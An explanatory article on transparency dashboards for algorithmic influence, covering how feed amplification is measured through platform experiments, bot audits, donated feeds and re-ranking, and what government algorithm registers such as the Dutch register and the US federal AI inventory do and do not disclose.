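# Transparency dashboards for algorithmic influence in public life

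## What is a transparency dashboard, and how is it like a weather forecast?

A transparency dashboard is a public display, updated on a schedule, of facts about the use or effects of algorithms. The term covers government registers of algorithms in use, databases of decisions by online platforms, and trackers that follow news feeds or chatbots. Their purpose is that people outside a company or government agency should be able to monitor the systems that shape what they read, are told and receive.

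A woman in the Netherlands who lives on benefits and follows politics on her phone might spend a minute in the morning checking a transparency dashboard, much as she would check the forecast for rain. She could look up what her feed is promoting this week, whether a popular chatbot has changed its answers about the coming election, and which algorithm scored her benefit claim.

Parts of that page already exist. The Canadian Digital Media Research Network publishes *The Canadian Information Ecosystem*, an interactive dashboard with monthly data from social media and surveys. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025) reports the answers of 12 language models to more than 12,000 questions, collected across more than 100 days. *Risk-oriented prioritisation* (2025), an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes a program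 that UWV, a benefits agency, has used since November 2025 to sort reports that a claimant may be breaking the rules. None of the three would quite satisfy the woman with the phone. The Canadian figures describe a country rather than her feed, the chatbot study covered a single election season, and the register entry explains what the program is for without giving its results.

### Terms

Algorithmic influence is the difference an algorithm makes to what people see, are told or are granted, compared with what would have happened without it. The comparison is the difficult part. A feed full of election stories is weak evidence of the algorithm's influence if everyone the reader follows was posting about the election anyway. Measuring that influence requires a baseline, for example the same posts in plain time order. The operator is the company or public body that runs the algorithm, which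 is the platform for the feed and UWV for the benefit claim.

It matters who produced the information. A self-report is information that the operator chose, produced and published, such as UWV's register entry, while an independent measurement comes from someone else. In *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2016), the journalism researcher Diakopoulos writes that organisations use disclosure for "strategic impression management", and he does not expect them to volunteer anything that would seriously damage their image. Where disclosure carries that risk, he prefers legal duties to disclose, routine audits or outside testing.

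Diakopoulos tried the last of these on Uber's surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high. Uber said that higher fares bring more drivers onto the road. He analysed a month of prices in Washington, D.C., and his results indicated that surge pricing mostly moved drivers who were already working. Neighbourhoods with high surge prices gained cars while others were left with longer waits, which the public could not have learned from a description of the pricing formula.

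The Uber case also shows the difference between measuring an algorithm's effects and listing the systems in use. People can learn from a list that an algorithm exists, who runs it and for what purpose, but they need a measurement to learn what it does. Diakopoulos gives the examples of crash tests and restaurant inspections. Car buyers can read the crash results without seeing the engineering, and diners can read the hygiene score without the recipes. He thinks that aggregate results of this kind would inform the public far better than source code. UWV's entry belongs with the lists. It gives the purpose, the safeguards and the program's three steps (collect the reports, add data from UWV's own systems, put them in order of priority), but it contains no error rate and no count of people whom UWV investigated needlessly. The publisher's identity doesn't determine the kind of display, since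 an operator can publish measurements and an outsider can compile a list.

### Why the weather forecast works

Few kinds of public information reach people as often as weather forecasts. Lazo, Morss and Demuth (2009) surveyed 1,520 Americans online in November 2006 for *300 Billion Served* and found that 96.4% used them. The average user got a forecast 115 times a month, or nearly four times a day, and 87% of all respondents got one at least daily. Across all American adults, that came to about 300 billion forecasts a year.

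A newer figure is lower. In YouGov's *Weather Forecasts* (2025), a December poll of 1,100 US adult citizens, 56% said they read, watched or listened to their local forecast at least once a day. This does not necessarily mean that interest has fallen, because Lazo and colleagues added up ten separate sources and counted forecasts that people happened to hear on the radio, while YouGov asked a single question. The habit also varies with age. In the YouGov poll, 71% of people aged 65 and over said they check at least once a day, compared with 32% of those under 30.

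People check weather forecasts partly because they are always fresh and take almost no effort to check. Forecasts also cover the place where people are. More than 90% of the forecast users whom Lazo and colleagues surveyed looked up their own city or area more than half the time. Forecasts also bear on something people are about to do. Respondents used them most for choices that were largely their own, such as what to wear or how to spend the weekend. In the YouGov poll, 21% said the forecast affected their plans always or most of the time, and another 51% said it sometimes did. An earlier YouGov survey, from April 2023, found that 53% prepared more often than not for the weather they had heard about, for example by taking an umbrella.

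These features explain why people look at forecasts. People can also check the forecasts, because they see the next day's weather for themselves. Among the users in the 2006 survey, 85% had high or very high confidence in forecasts for less than a day ahead, while 78% had low or very low confidence in forecasts for one to two weeks ahead. That pattern is roughly right, since long-range forecasts are less accurate, and Lazo and colleagues think people learned it through experience.

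Only about 9% of the forecasts people received came directly from the web pages or radio service of the National Weather Service, the government agency behind most American forecasting. The rest came mainly through television, commercial and public radio, newspapers and other websites. Checking a transparency dashboard's information could likewise become routine even if few people visit its official page.

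### Where the comparison fails

Anyone can look up and see the same sky as their neighbours, but readers have no such shared view of a social media feed. In 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, blocked news on both services in Canada. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at McGill University and the University of Toronto, estimates that this removed 11 million views of journalism a day, and says that three quarters of Canadians never noticed. A year after the ban began, *Old News, New Reality* (Parker, Ross and colleagues, 2024) found that only 22% of Canadians knew of it. The figure was no higher among people who said they used these platforms to get news. One reason may be that 36% of users still came across some news through workarounds. In June 2026 the observatory reported, in *Canada's online information ecosystem has fundamentally changed*, that most people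 still did not realise that news organisations could not publish on Facebook and Instagram.

Meta's ban was a company policy, not a ranking algorithm, so it is only indirect evidence of how well people detect slanted feeds. But it was about as crude a change as a platform can make. If most users missed the removal of nearly all journalism, they seem unlikely to notice a ranking system moving one party's posts a few places down.

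Another difference is that a meteorologist cannot change the weather to fit the forecast, whereas an operator can change both the algorithm and the method of counting the figure on the dashboard. A reader who sees only the figure may notice neither change. The political scientists Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, analysed a similar problem, in which legislators must supervise agencies that have more expertise than they do. A legislator can learn what an agency is doing by watching it directly, reading its report or listening to a knowledgeable third party. Direct watching takes so much time that it defeats much of the purpose of delegating the work. The agency may be reluctant to share what it knows, and the third party may have interests of its own and misrepresent what the agency did.

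Lupia and McCubbins conclude that to learn from an informant, people must know something about the informant's motives. This is rarely a worry with weather, since a forecaster gains little by wrongly predicting sunshine. A platform, however, could harm itself by publishing evidence that its feed is slanted. The motives of outside observers matter too. Readers of the Canadian network's election monitoring may reasonably want to know that its money comes from a programme of Canadian Heritage, a federal government department, although this is not evidence of bias.

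Finally, people often can't act on what a dashboard tells them the way they can take an umbrella when rain is forecast. Lazo and colleagues found that people used forecasts less for activities they probably could not change much, such as how to get to work. Many encounters with algorithms are similarly hard to change. Another entry in the Dutch register, *Social domain* (2025), describes a program that about 50 municipalities use to determine whether an applicant is eligible for social assistance and related benefits. A resident who dislikes what she reads there cannot take her application to another municipality.

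People may well look at a display of algorithms simply to know what it shows, as many do with weather forecasts. About 85% of forecast users said that more than half the time they checked simply to know what the weather would be like. Lazo and colleagues could not tell whether this was entertainment, a way of keeping watch for later decisions, or a reason respondents had trouble putting into words. But looking at the display can affect the operator only if somebody is able to act on what people see there.

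### Police patrols, fire alarms and the watchful citizen

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, described two ways the US Congress can supervise agencies, which they called police patrols and fire alarms. Raustiala (2004), in *Police Patrols & Fire Alarms in the NAAEC*, explains the difference. In police-patrol oversight, a central authority actively and systematically searches for violations through hearings, audits and inspections, and bears the cost of the search. In fire-alarm oversight, the authority relies on affected people and interested groups to report problems. This shifts much of the cost onto them and draws on knowledge that inspectors don't have.

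The Netherlands recently had a patrol of this kind. In February, DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that justice ministry inspectors had criticised the probation service for using error-ridden algorithms to assess the risk that prisoners and suspects in custody will offend again. The service uses its algorithm in about 44,000 cases a year. This patrol came after earlier alarms, since the inspection was part of a wider study of government algorithms that followed scandals over childcare benefits and student loans.

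Raustiala studied a formal fire alarm, the complaint process under an environmental agreement that accompanied the North American free trade treaty. Any resident or private group in Canada, Mexico or the United States can allege that one of the three governments is failing to enforce its environmental law. A secretariat decides whether to ask that government for a response, and then whether to recommend a "factual record", a published account of the case. The three countries' environment ministers, including the one whose government is accused, vote on whether to prepare the record and again on whether to release it. Between 1995 and the publication of Raustiala's article, the secretariat received 43 submissions and completed nine records.

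A dashboard on its own is neither a patrol nor an alarm. Lupia and McCubbins count an agency's own report as a kind of fire alarm, whereas Raustiala treats reliance on self-reports as a separate case. His usage suits this subject better, because an alarm that only the operator can ring offers the public little protection. A dashboard can, however, help watchdogs notice problems and give them grounds to complain. The Canadian network runs a public tipline beside its monthly dashboard, and its staff review every tip. In April 2026 the Media Ecosystem Observatory identified 20 inauthentic YouTube channels, with nearly 40 million views, that were pushing AI-generated videos that made Alberta's secession and its annexation by the United States seem normal. It analysed 4,474 videos, published its assessment and called on YouTube to disclose what it knew. News organisations reported the story, and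 the channels came down. This is the observatory's own account, and the order of events does not prove that publicity caused the removal. The case also lacked a fire brigade in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, since the pressure came from publicity and the observatory mentions no investigation by a public authority.

This asks less of ordinary people than the word "oversight" might suggest. In *Changing Concepts of Democracy*, a 1998 talk, the sociologist Schudson argued that the ideal of the fully informed citizen came from American reform movements around 1900 and has always demanded too much. He proposed the "monitorial citizen", who "scans (rather than reads) the informational environment" and can be roused on many issues when necessary. He compared such citizens to parents at a community pool, who look idle but are watching the children and will move if something happens. Schudson thought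 experts and institutions were still needed. People trust inspectors to see that milk is pasteurised, and he expected democracy to need a similar division of labour. He also conceded that monitorial citizens may have no idea what to do with the information they gather.

A parent watching a pool can see when a child is in trouble, but the Canadians who kept scrolling after Meta removed the news saw nothing to alarm them. A dashboard for the kind of citizen Schudson describes therefore has to make the problem visible.

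### Would it look different if things were going badly?

The question to ask of any transparency dashboard is whether it would look different if things were going badly. Lupia and McCubbins describe learning as a change in what a person believes after receiving a signal, so if her beliefs stay the same, she has learned nothing. A dashboard that would look the same in good times and bad gives her no reason to change her mind about how things are going, however much detail it contains. A reading's diagnostic value is how far it should change her mind.

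UWV's register entry does poorly here. Its stated purpose, three steps and list of safeguards could all remain accurate, with no need for UWV to change them, even if the program began to push twice as many blameless claimants to the top of the pile. Claimants can still learn from the entry that the program exists and whom to contact about it. In the municipal entry, the line for an impact assessment reads "Field not filled in", which shows a gap in the paperwork but not whether the program turns away people who qualify.

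A display can also change without showing whether matters have got worse. In the election study, the researchers converted each chatbot answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measured its distance from a reference answer, and plotted that distance over time. They caution that the size of the distance has no meaningful interpretation and that drawing several of these lines on one chart can mislead. A sudden jump in a line would show that the answers had changed, but a person would have to read them to find out whether they had become less accurate.

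The Canadian estimate of news views does better. It showed daily views falling by 11 million after the ban, while most users noticed nothing, and it did not depend on Meta's willingness to report the loss.

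## How is an algorithm's influence on a feed measured?

The Canadian researchers could compare views of journalism before and after Meta's ban. Ranking algorithms rarely provide such a clear before-and-after comparison, because they run all the time, respond to each user's habits and change without notice. Researchers therefore have to find or build a baseline, and their choice of baseline can reverse the result.

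### The amplification ratio

Researchers often express influence on a feed as an amplification ratio. For a set of posts, such as everything that one party's politicians write, the formula is:

amplification ratio = how often users see the posts in the ranked feed ÷ how often comparable users see them in the baseline feed

A ratio of 1 means ranking makes no difference, 2 means people see the posts twice as often, and 0.5 means half as often. Some studies give the same figure as a percentage above or below the baseline, so a ratio of 1.2 becomes 20% above.

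The most common baseline is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compares the ranked and chronological feeds of the same Twitter users in February 2023. Elon Musk, who owned the platform, gained far more from ranking than any other account. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) covers the same platform, by then called X, during the 2024 presidential election, and uses the feeds of politically balanced test accounts as its baseline. Compared with those feeds, Musk was among the people whose posts X reduced most for left-leaning test accounts. The two findings are compatible, since ranking can show Musk's posts to far more people than a chronological feed would and still show them less to left-leaning users than to others. Readers would therefore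 learn very little from a dashboard figure for "Musk's amplification" unless it named the baseline.

Chronological feeds are not neutral either, because they favour accounts that post often, which makes them easy to spam. They can also be built in more than one way. In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility*, Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) simulated a network of 1,000 users. One of their chronological feeds took the newest posts from the whole network, while another gave up to 60% of its space to accounts the user followed. Because the two were not equivalent, the researchers compared each ranking algorithm only with the chronological feed that drew on the same pool of posts.

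### Experiments on the platform

The operator can best measure amplification because it can randomly assign users to a ranked or a chronological feed. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so any large difference in what they see should come from the feed.

Twitter set up such an experiment in 2016, when it introduced ranking but kept a random 1% of its users worldwide on the chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) compared this group, which had nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of users on the ranked feed. They tracked posts from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020, and counted a post as seen when at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

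In six of the seven countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The difference in Germany was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives, or ratios of 1.43 and 2.67. A reader who saw only the Liberal figure might conclude that Twitter favoured the Liberals.

The result also depended on how the researchers grouped the posts. When they analysed politicians individually, they found no link between party and amplification. They explain that politicians in a party may reach overlapping audiences, so the party's combined reach can grow even where its members do no better than their rivals. For news outlets, the result varied with whose political bias ratings the researchers used. With ratings from AllSides, the partisan right was amplified marginally more than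 the partisan left. With ratings from Ad Fontes Media, the partisan left had low amplification, and there was little difference among most other groups.

Even this experiment lacked a clean baseline, because users on the chronological feed still saw posts that people on the ranked feed had found and shared. Huszár and colleagues expect that this made the measured differences too small. Twitter also used the experiment to improve its ranking, so the algorithm changed during the years of comparison. Twitter ran the test and its staff helped write it up, so the study is a self-report, although its findings were not flattering to the company.

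Meta worked with academics on a similar experiment during the 2020 US election. Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, which moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarization.

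Researchers later disputed what the default feed had been. Courthouse News reports that Meta made 63 emergency "break glass" changes at the start of November 2020 to push down untrustworthy sources on Facebook. Guess and colleagues had not accounted for them. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that five social scientists raised the problem in a letter to *Science* in September 2024. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, the critics show that the emergency measures reduced misinformation in the ranked feed. The chronological feed may therefore have looked worse only because Meta had temporarily reduced misinformation in the feed it was compared with. The criticism is about exposure to misinformation and doesn't overturn the finding on attitudes, although that finding also rests on a comparison with a feed that Meta was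 altering.

Outsiders can sometimes run an experiment without the operator's help. In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked feed ("For you") and a chronological one ("Following"). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used that choice in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They recruited active American users through YouGov, randomly assigned each to one feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

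Among the 24% of participants who had used the chronological feed before the experiment, switching to the ranked feed shifted several opinions to the right. Those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable than those who stayed on the chronological feed (about 25% against 20%). They were also 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. These estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the Trump question, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points.

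The other 76% had used the ranked feed, and switching to the chronological feed had no significant effect on their political opinions. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because of the accounts people follow. Participants who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. People who switch ranking off keep the accounts they already follow, so much of the content the algorithm led them to stays in their feed. Another possible reason is that people who had chosen the chronological feed were different to begin with. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they cannot rule out differences in temperament.

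### Artificial accounts

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers set up artificial accounts or clean browsers, make them behave in a fixed way and record what the algorithm shows them. They can do this without involving the operator or any users. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Guide to Investigating Social Media Algorithms* gives the example of *The Wall Street Journal*, which ran 100 TikTok accounts to learn how lingering on a video or rewatching it changed what the accounts were shown next.

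In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) audited YouTube's French news section in the twelve weeks before the first round of the 2022 presidential election. Their bots ran more than 12,000 sessions, each in a browser with no cookies or viewing history. A bot opened the news section, picked a video at random, watched it for about five minutes and then let autoplay choose four more. The bots also collected the about 1.31 million recommendations that YouTube displayed beside the videos.

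Television, radio, newspapers and news websites together lost 28.6% of their recommendations between the first video and the fifth, while channels made for YouTube gained 27.5%. These figures are better evidence of a drift away from journalism than of Figeac and colleagues' conclusion that YouTube puts established journalism at a disadvantage from the outset. At the first video, established outlets received about 210,000 recommendations, compared with about 51,000 for channels made for YouTube. Television was still ahead of those channels at the fifth.

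Among videos from politicians, the far left and far right received nearly all the recommendations from the first step onwards. The paper's totals for these videos are inconsistent, so the size of the imbalance is less certain than the pattern. There are at least two possible explanations. YouTube may favour the extremes, or politicians such as Jean-Luc Mélenchon, whom the study classes as far left, may publish more videos that people want to watch. Figeac and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of the supply of videos. The study shows what a newcomer to the news section would have seen, but it does not estimate the algorithm's influence because it has no version of the section without the algorithm for comparison.

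Most users already have a history on a platform, and critics of sock-puppet audits object that feeds largely reflect those past choices. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) addressed this on YouTube with "counterfactual bots". The bots work in pairs modelled on a real user. One replays the person's choices, while the other picks at random from the algorithm's recommendations. If the second bot ends up with more partisan videos than the first, the algorithm is adding partisan content beyond the user's own taste. According to Figeac and colleagues, this line of work found that recommendations moderated what people watched, and that preferences explained most of the differences in partisan viewing.

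Bots are cheap enough to run every day, and researchers can make them behave exactly the same way each time. But bots have no opinions to change, so an audit that uses them can measure only exposure.

### Feeds that people donate

In data donation, volunteers give researchers a record of what they saw on a platform, either by downloading their history or by installing a browser extension that records the feed. European data protection law makes this easier by requiring platforms to give users access to their own data. GIJN describes how a reporter for the news site Documented collected TikTok viewing archives from five Senegalese migrants to the United States and found many videos with false or misleading advice about immigration procedures. The archives were good evidence of what the migrants had watched, but there was no baseline for judging how much of it was due to the algorithm.

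Donated feeds can be used to measure an algorithm's influence when each volunteer supplies both a chronological and a ranked version. Efstratiou and colleagues reanalysed the paired feeds of 806 Twitter users from February 2023. More than three quarters leaned left, so the researchers matched each of the 188 right-leaning users with a similar left-leaning one and worked mainly with those 376 people. Musk appeared in 94 of their chronological feeds and 179 of their ranked ones. Right-leaning accounts in general also gained from ranking, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether Musk had replied to or reposted an account, whether it was verified and how it wrote, including how agitating its posts were. An amplification ratio for the right could therefore be the same whether an operator favoured conservatives or rewarded provocation.

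Gauthier and colleagues also collected paired feeds, using a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts each participant would see in the ranked feed and in the chronological one. Conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed, compared with about 3% for liberal posts. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed, though some of that drop may occur because chronological order favours outlets that publish all day.

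Only 784 participants ran the extension at the first survey, about 13% of those who completed that survey, even though the researchers offered extra money. People willing to install such a tool on a desktop computer may differ from those who scroll on a phone.

The same data show that an algorithm can change the chronological baseline it is measured against. By the end of the experiment, people who had moved to the ranked feed were following different accounts, so their chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. If a dashboard compared ranked with chronological feeds month after month, the ratio could therefore drift towards 1 while the algorithm's total influence was growing.

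### Re-ranking a live feed

Browser tools can also change a feed as it loads, so outsiders can test their own algorithms on a platform that has not agreed to help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024 and reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published the study in 2025.

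Participants installed an extension that intercepted the feed and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model there checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days without any change, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others for a week. Control groups kept their normal feeds. About 74% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed no effect on their experience.

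The researchers measured affective polarization, which is dislike of the opposing party and its supporters, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. Compared with their control groups, people who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals only just exclude zero. The treatments also differed greatly in strength, since one cut exposure by 91% and the other raised it by 23%.

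Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X at once in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to either their normal feeds or one of five alternative rankings over six months around the 2024 US election. Some of the rankings promoted constructive posts, and one added articles from trustworthy news sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small effect. They did not detectably change support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news.

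Re-ranking isolates one element of a feed. But it compares the researchers' algorithm with the platform's, so it does not measure the effect of the platform's algorithm compared with having none. The extension works only on desktop computers, while most social media use happens on phones. A tool that a few thousand people use also cannot show how politicians and journalists would write if everyone's feed changed.

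### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict among these experiments comes from differences in what they compared. Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms had no detectable political effect, X's moved opinions to the right without increasing hostility between the parties, and re-ranking X's feed reduced that hostility.

Guess and colleagues switched ranking off on Facebook in 2020 and found no significant change in attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found the same when they switched it off on X, but attitudes did change when they switched it on, a comparison the Facebook experiment did not make. The 2020 result is therefore weak evidence that Facebook's algorithm had never influenced anyone.

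The outcomes differ too. Gauthier and colleagues found that views on current issues changed, but found no change in affective polarization or party loyalty, which are probably harder to shift in seven weeks. Piccardi and colleagues did shift affective polarization, but they had selected the posts most likely to cause it and, for one group, moved them so far down the feed that people saw few of them. Switching to time order changes many things about a feed at once, and some of those changes may cancel each other out.

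Longer experiments do not necessarily find larger effects. Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of about 2 degrees after a week of re-ranking, while a six-month experiment found 1.5. Stray and colleagues treat these figures as similar, but the first measures warmth towards the other party and the second measures the gap between feelings towards one's own party and the other. The one-week estimate also has a wide confidence interval, from 0.15 to 4.06, which includes the smaller figure. A longer experiment does give people time to follow new accounts, which seems to have mattered on X.

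Finally, a result for one platform in one year may not hold for another platform or year. Twitter's ranking already favoured the mainstream right in 2020, two years before Musk bought the company, but Gauthier and colleagues caution that the effects they found depend partly on the owner's preferences. Operators can also change an algorithm in the middle of a study without telling anyone, as the dispute over Facebook showed.

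### How many feeds does a weekly figure need?

Suppose a dashboard reports each week the average share of people's feeds taken up by one party's posts. The share is 24% in ranked feeds and 20% in time-ordered feeds, which gives an amplification ratio of 1.2 and a gap of 4 percentage points. Feeds vary a great deal from person to person. In the 2023 study of Twitter users, about 30% of timelines had no political posts. So assume the party's share has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across accounts.

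If each group contains n different accounts, the 95% margin of error for the gap is:

1.96 × 15 × √(2/n)

This comes to about 1.9 points with 500 accounts per group and about 4.2 with 100. The last column of the table gives the margin for a week-to-week change in the gap if the dashboard draws new accounts each week.

| Accounts per group | Margin of error for the gap | Plausible range for a measured gap of 4 points | Margin for a week-to-week change |
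|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±4.2 | −0.2 to 8.2 | ±5.9 |
| 500 | ±1.9 | 2.1 to 5.9 | ±2.6 |
| 2,000 | ±0.9 | 3.1 to 4.9 | ±1.3 |

With 100 accounts per group, readers could not distinguish the gap from zero in a weekly reading. With 500 they could, but if the gap then grew from 4 points to 6, they could not distinguish the increase from chance. At least for that week, the dashboard would fail the test of looking different when things were going badly. Even if ranking had no effect, about one weekly reading in twenty would fall outside the margin, producing two or three false alarms a year.

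Paired feeds require far fewer people, because each person serves as their own comparison. If the party's share of a person's ranked feed and its share of their chronological feed had a correlation of 0.8, 100 people who donated both feeds would give the same margin of error as two separate groups of 500 accounts each. A dashboard can also average several weeks of data, but changes will then take longer to show up. Neither method corrects the bias that arises when volunteers differ from other users.

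A dashboard could therefore publish a daily or weekly figure for exposure, using bots or a few hundred donated pairs of feeds, as long as it includes the baseline and margin of error. It could not feasibly publish a daily figure for effects on opinion. Gauthier and colleagues needed random assignment, two surveys and seven weeks to find shifts of around five points, and the plausible range still ran from almost nothing to ten. A dashboard could show the result and date of the latest such experiment beside its exposure figures, but readers could not infer from a one-day rise in the party's share of the feed whether anyone had changed their mind.

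## What do government registers of algorithms show?

The public learns about government algorithms mainly from algorithm registers, because these algorithms are hard to study from outside. Researchers can open an account to study a social media feed, but they can't easily file test claims with a benefits agency and watch how its software ranks them. A register is a public list of the algorithms that government bodies use, with answers to a standard set of questions about each one. The government bodies themselves supply nearly all of this information.

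### From two cities to national registers

In September 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki became the first cities to publish algorithm registers (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, 2026). The UK launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing government algorithms, in 2021. The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022. In the United States, a 2020 census of 142 federal agencies found 157 uses of AI at 64 of them (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, 2026). An executive order and a law, the Advancing American AI Act, then required agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses.

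*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries on evidence up to September 2025. It found that 58% had some kind of framework on AI transparency, but only 18% required disclosure of the government's own AI systems.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi made an early case for registers in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service* (2020), which drew on Amsterdam and Helsinki. He presented them as a way to establish AI as a transparent and trustworthy public service. Part of their appeal is that the government discloses systems without waiting for a request, so residents can learn about systems they would not have known to ask about.

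Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen objected in *Dutch Comfort* (2022) that the two cities had registered "largely uncontentious bureaucratic municipal uses of AI" and left out sensitive ones such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. They regarded this selection as a political act. They also warned that academic enthusiasm for registers could encourage "ethics theater", meaning visible measures that have little substance but give a false sense of oversight.

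The complaint about selection applies less to the national registers that followed. The Dutch register now includes UWV's program for sorting reports about benefit claimants, and the US inventory lists facial recognition and scores that predict reoffending. But coverage is still patchy. In a 2024 study of Dutch registers, Esther Nieuwenhuizen found that more than half of municipalities had registered nothing. Readers cannot tell from a register which systems it leaves out. The warning about false reassurance has held up better, since much depends on what agencies write about the systems they register.

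### Inside one entry

The Dutch national standard divides an entry into general information, responsible use, functioning and metadata. The US form is longer, with 36 fields in the 2025 release. One of the more informative entries is DHS-2408, in which the Department of Homeland Security describes a program called Hurricane Score.

The opening fields give the program's number, name, department and bureau. Under benefits, the department writes that the score "supports more consistent and efficient case reviews". It concedes that a wrong score could tighten or loosen the requirements placed on someone, and it names false positives as a source of error. It describes the score as one of many factors that staff consider in managing a case. Another field lists the demographic characteristics that the program uses. The department also states that the law precludes an appeal.

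People subject to these requirements can learn from this that the score exists, that it can be wrong and that they cannot appeal. The form has no field for an error rate, so they cannot tell how often the score is wrong. The agency reports only whether it has tested the system and whether it monitors it, and it could truthfully answer yes to both while errors doubled.

### Never asked or left blank

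Das and Guha (2026), two of the researchers who studied the US inventory, collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries for *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, and sorted the registers' questions into 23 comparable fields. They found only 17 national sources and had to exclude three of them. Australia's requires membership, while China's and India's let people look up entries, but the researchers could find no data release for either. Many other countries appear only in international collections.

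Every register in the comparison names the system and the body responsible for it. Most also give a description, the type of technology and the stage of development. Information that would help someone challenge a decision is much rarer:

| Subject of the question | Registers that ask, according to Das and Guha |
|---|---|
| Appeals | United States |
| Risks | Netherlands, United States |
| Legal basis | France, Netherlands |
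| External evaluation | France, United States |

The table may slightly understate what registers disclose. The UK's template has headings for risks and appeals, which the comparison does not count. Das and Guha also left out city registers, and Peljto and colleagues report that a voluntary standard developed with nine European cities calls for information on how people can object to a decision.

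Das and Guha call it a structural omission when a register's form lacks a question, and a reporting omission when an agency leaves a question blank. A blank beside "appeals" shows that the agency had a place to answer and did not use it, so a journalist or lawyer can ask why. If the form has no such field, every entry looks equally complete and readers may never think of the question. Officials have to enforce the existing form to fix a reporting omission, but a structural omission requires them to rewrite it.

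Because of this distinction, completion rates are a poor way to rank registers. Argentina's register covers only five of the 23 fields and Singapore's covers eight, and both are 100% complete. The US inventory covers 21 fields and has the lowest average completion, at 54.9%, but a half-complete US entry may still contain more information than a complete Argentine one. Across all the registers, 61.5% of the available fields were filled in for every eligible record, while 12.8% were filled in for less than half of them.

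### Three releases of the US inventory

The US form complicates this distinction because some of its questions apply only to certain systems. The questions also change between releases. Das and colleagues examined the releases for 2023, 2024 and 2025, which had 710, 2,133 and 3,611 entries. News coverage reported that federal uses of AI had more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, but the files they used show a rise of 69%. That figure is an unreliable measure of growth in AI use because the reporting rules also changed.

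The researchers first had to work out which entries described the same system. The 2024 file had no identification numbers, the formats in the other two years differed, and 704 entries in 2025 had no number at all. They linked entries whose numbers or titles matched, used software to suggest more pairs with similar wording, and checked the most likely suggestions by hand. This produced 1,332 matches between 2024 and 2025. An entry without a match may have been a new or discontinued system, or one that the agency had renamed.

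The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that runs the inventory, asked 10 questions in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. The questions it dropped in 2025 included whether a system could act without direct human involvement and whether documentation, such as performance figures, was available for review within the agency. In 2024, only 17.2% of entries reported complete documentation.

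The office also moved common commercial products to a separate file, in which each agency answers once for the whole organisation. In that file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The file has no questions about what data staff enter or who checks the results, so some of the most widely used AI in the federal government has no entry describing how any particular office uses it.

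#### Leaving the top category

In 2024, agencies had to say whether each use of AI was "rights-impacting", "safety-impacting", both or neither. The 2025 release combined the first two into a single "high-impact" category. Agencies have to answer the questions on testing, impact assessments, monitoring, staff training and appeals only for high-impact systems already in operation. Because agencies choose the category themselves, they also determine how much they must disclose.

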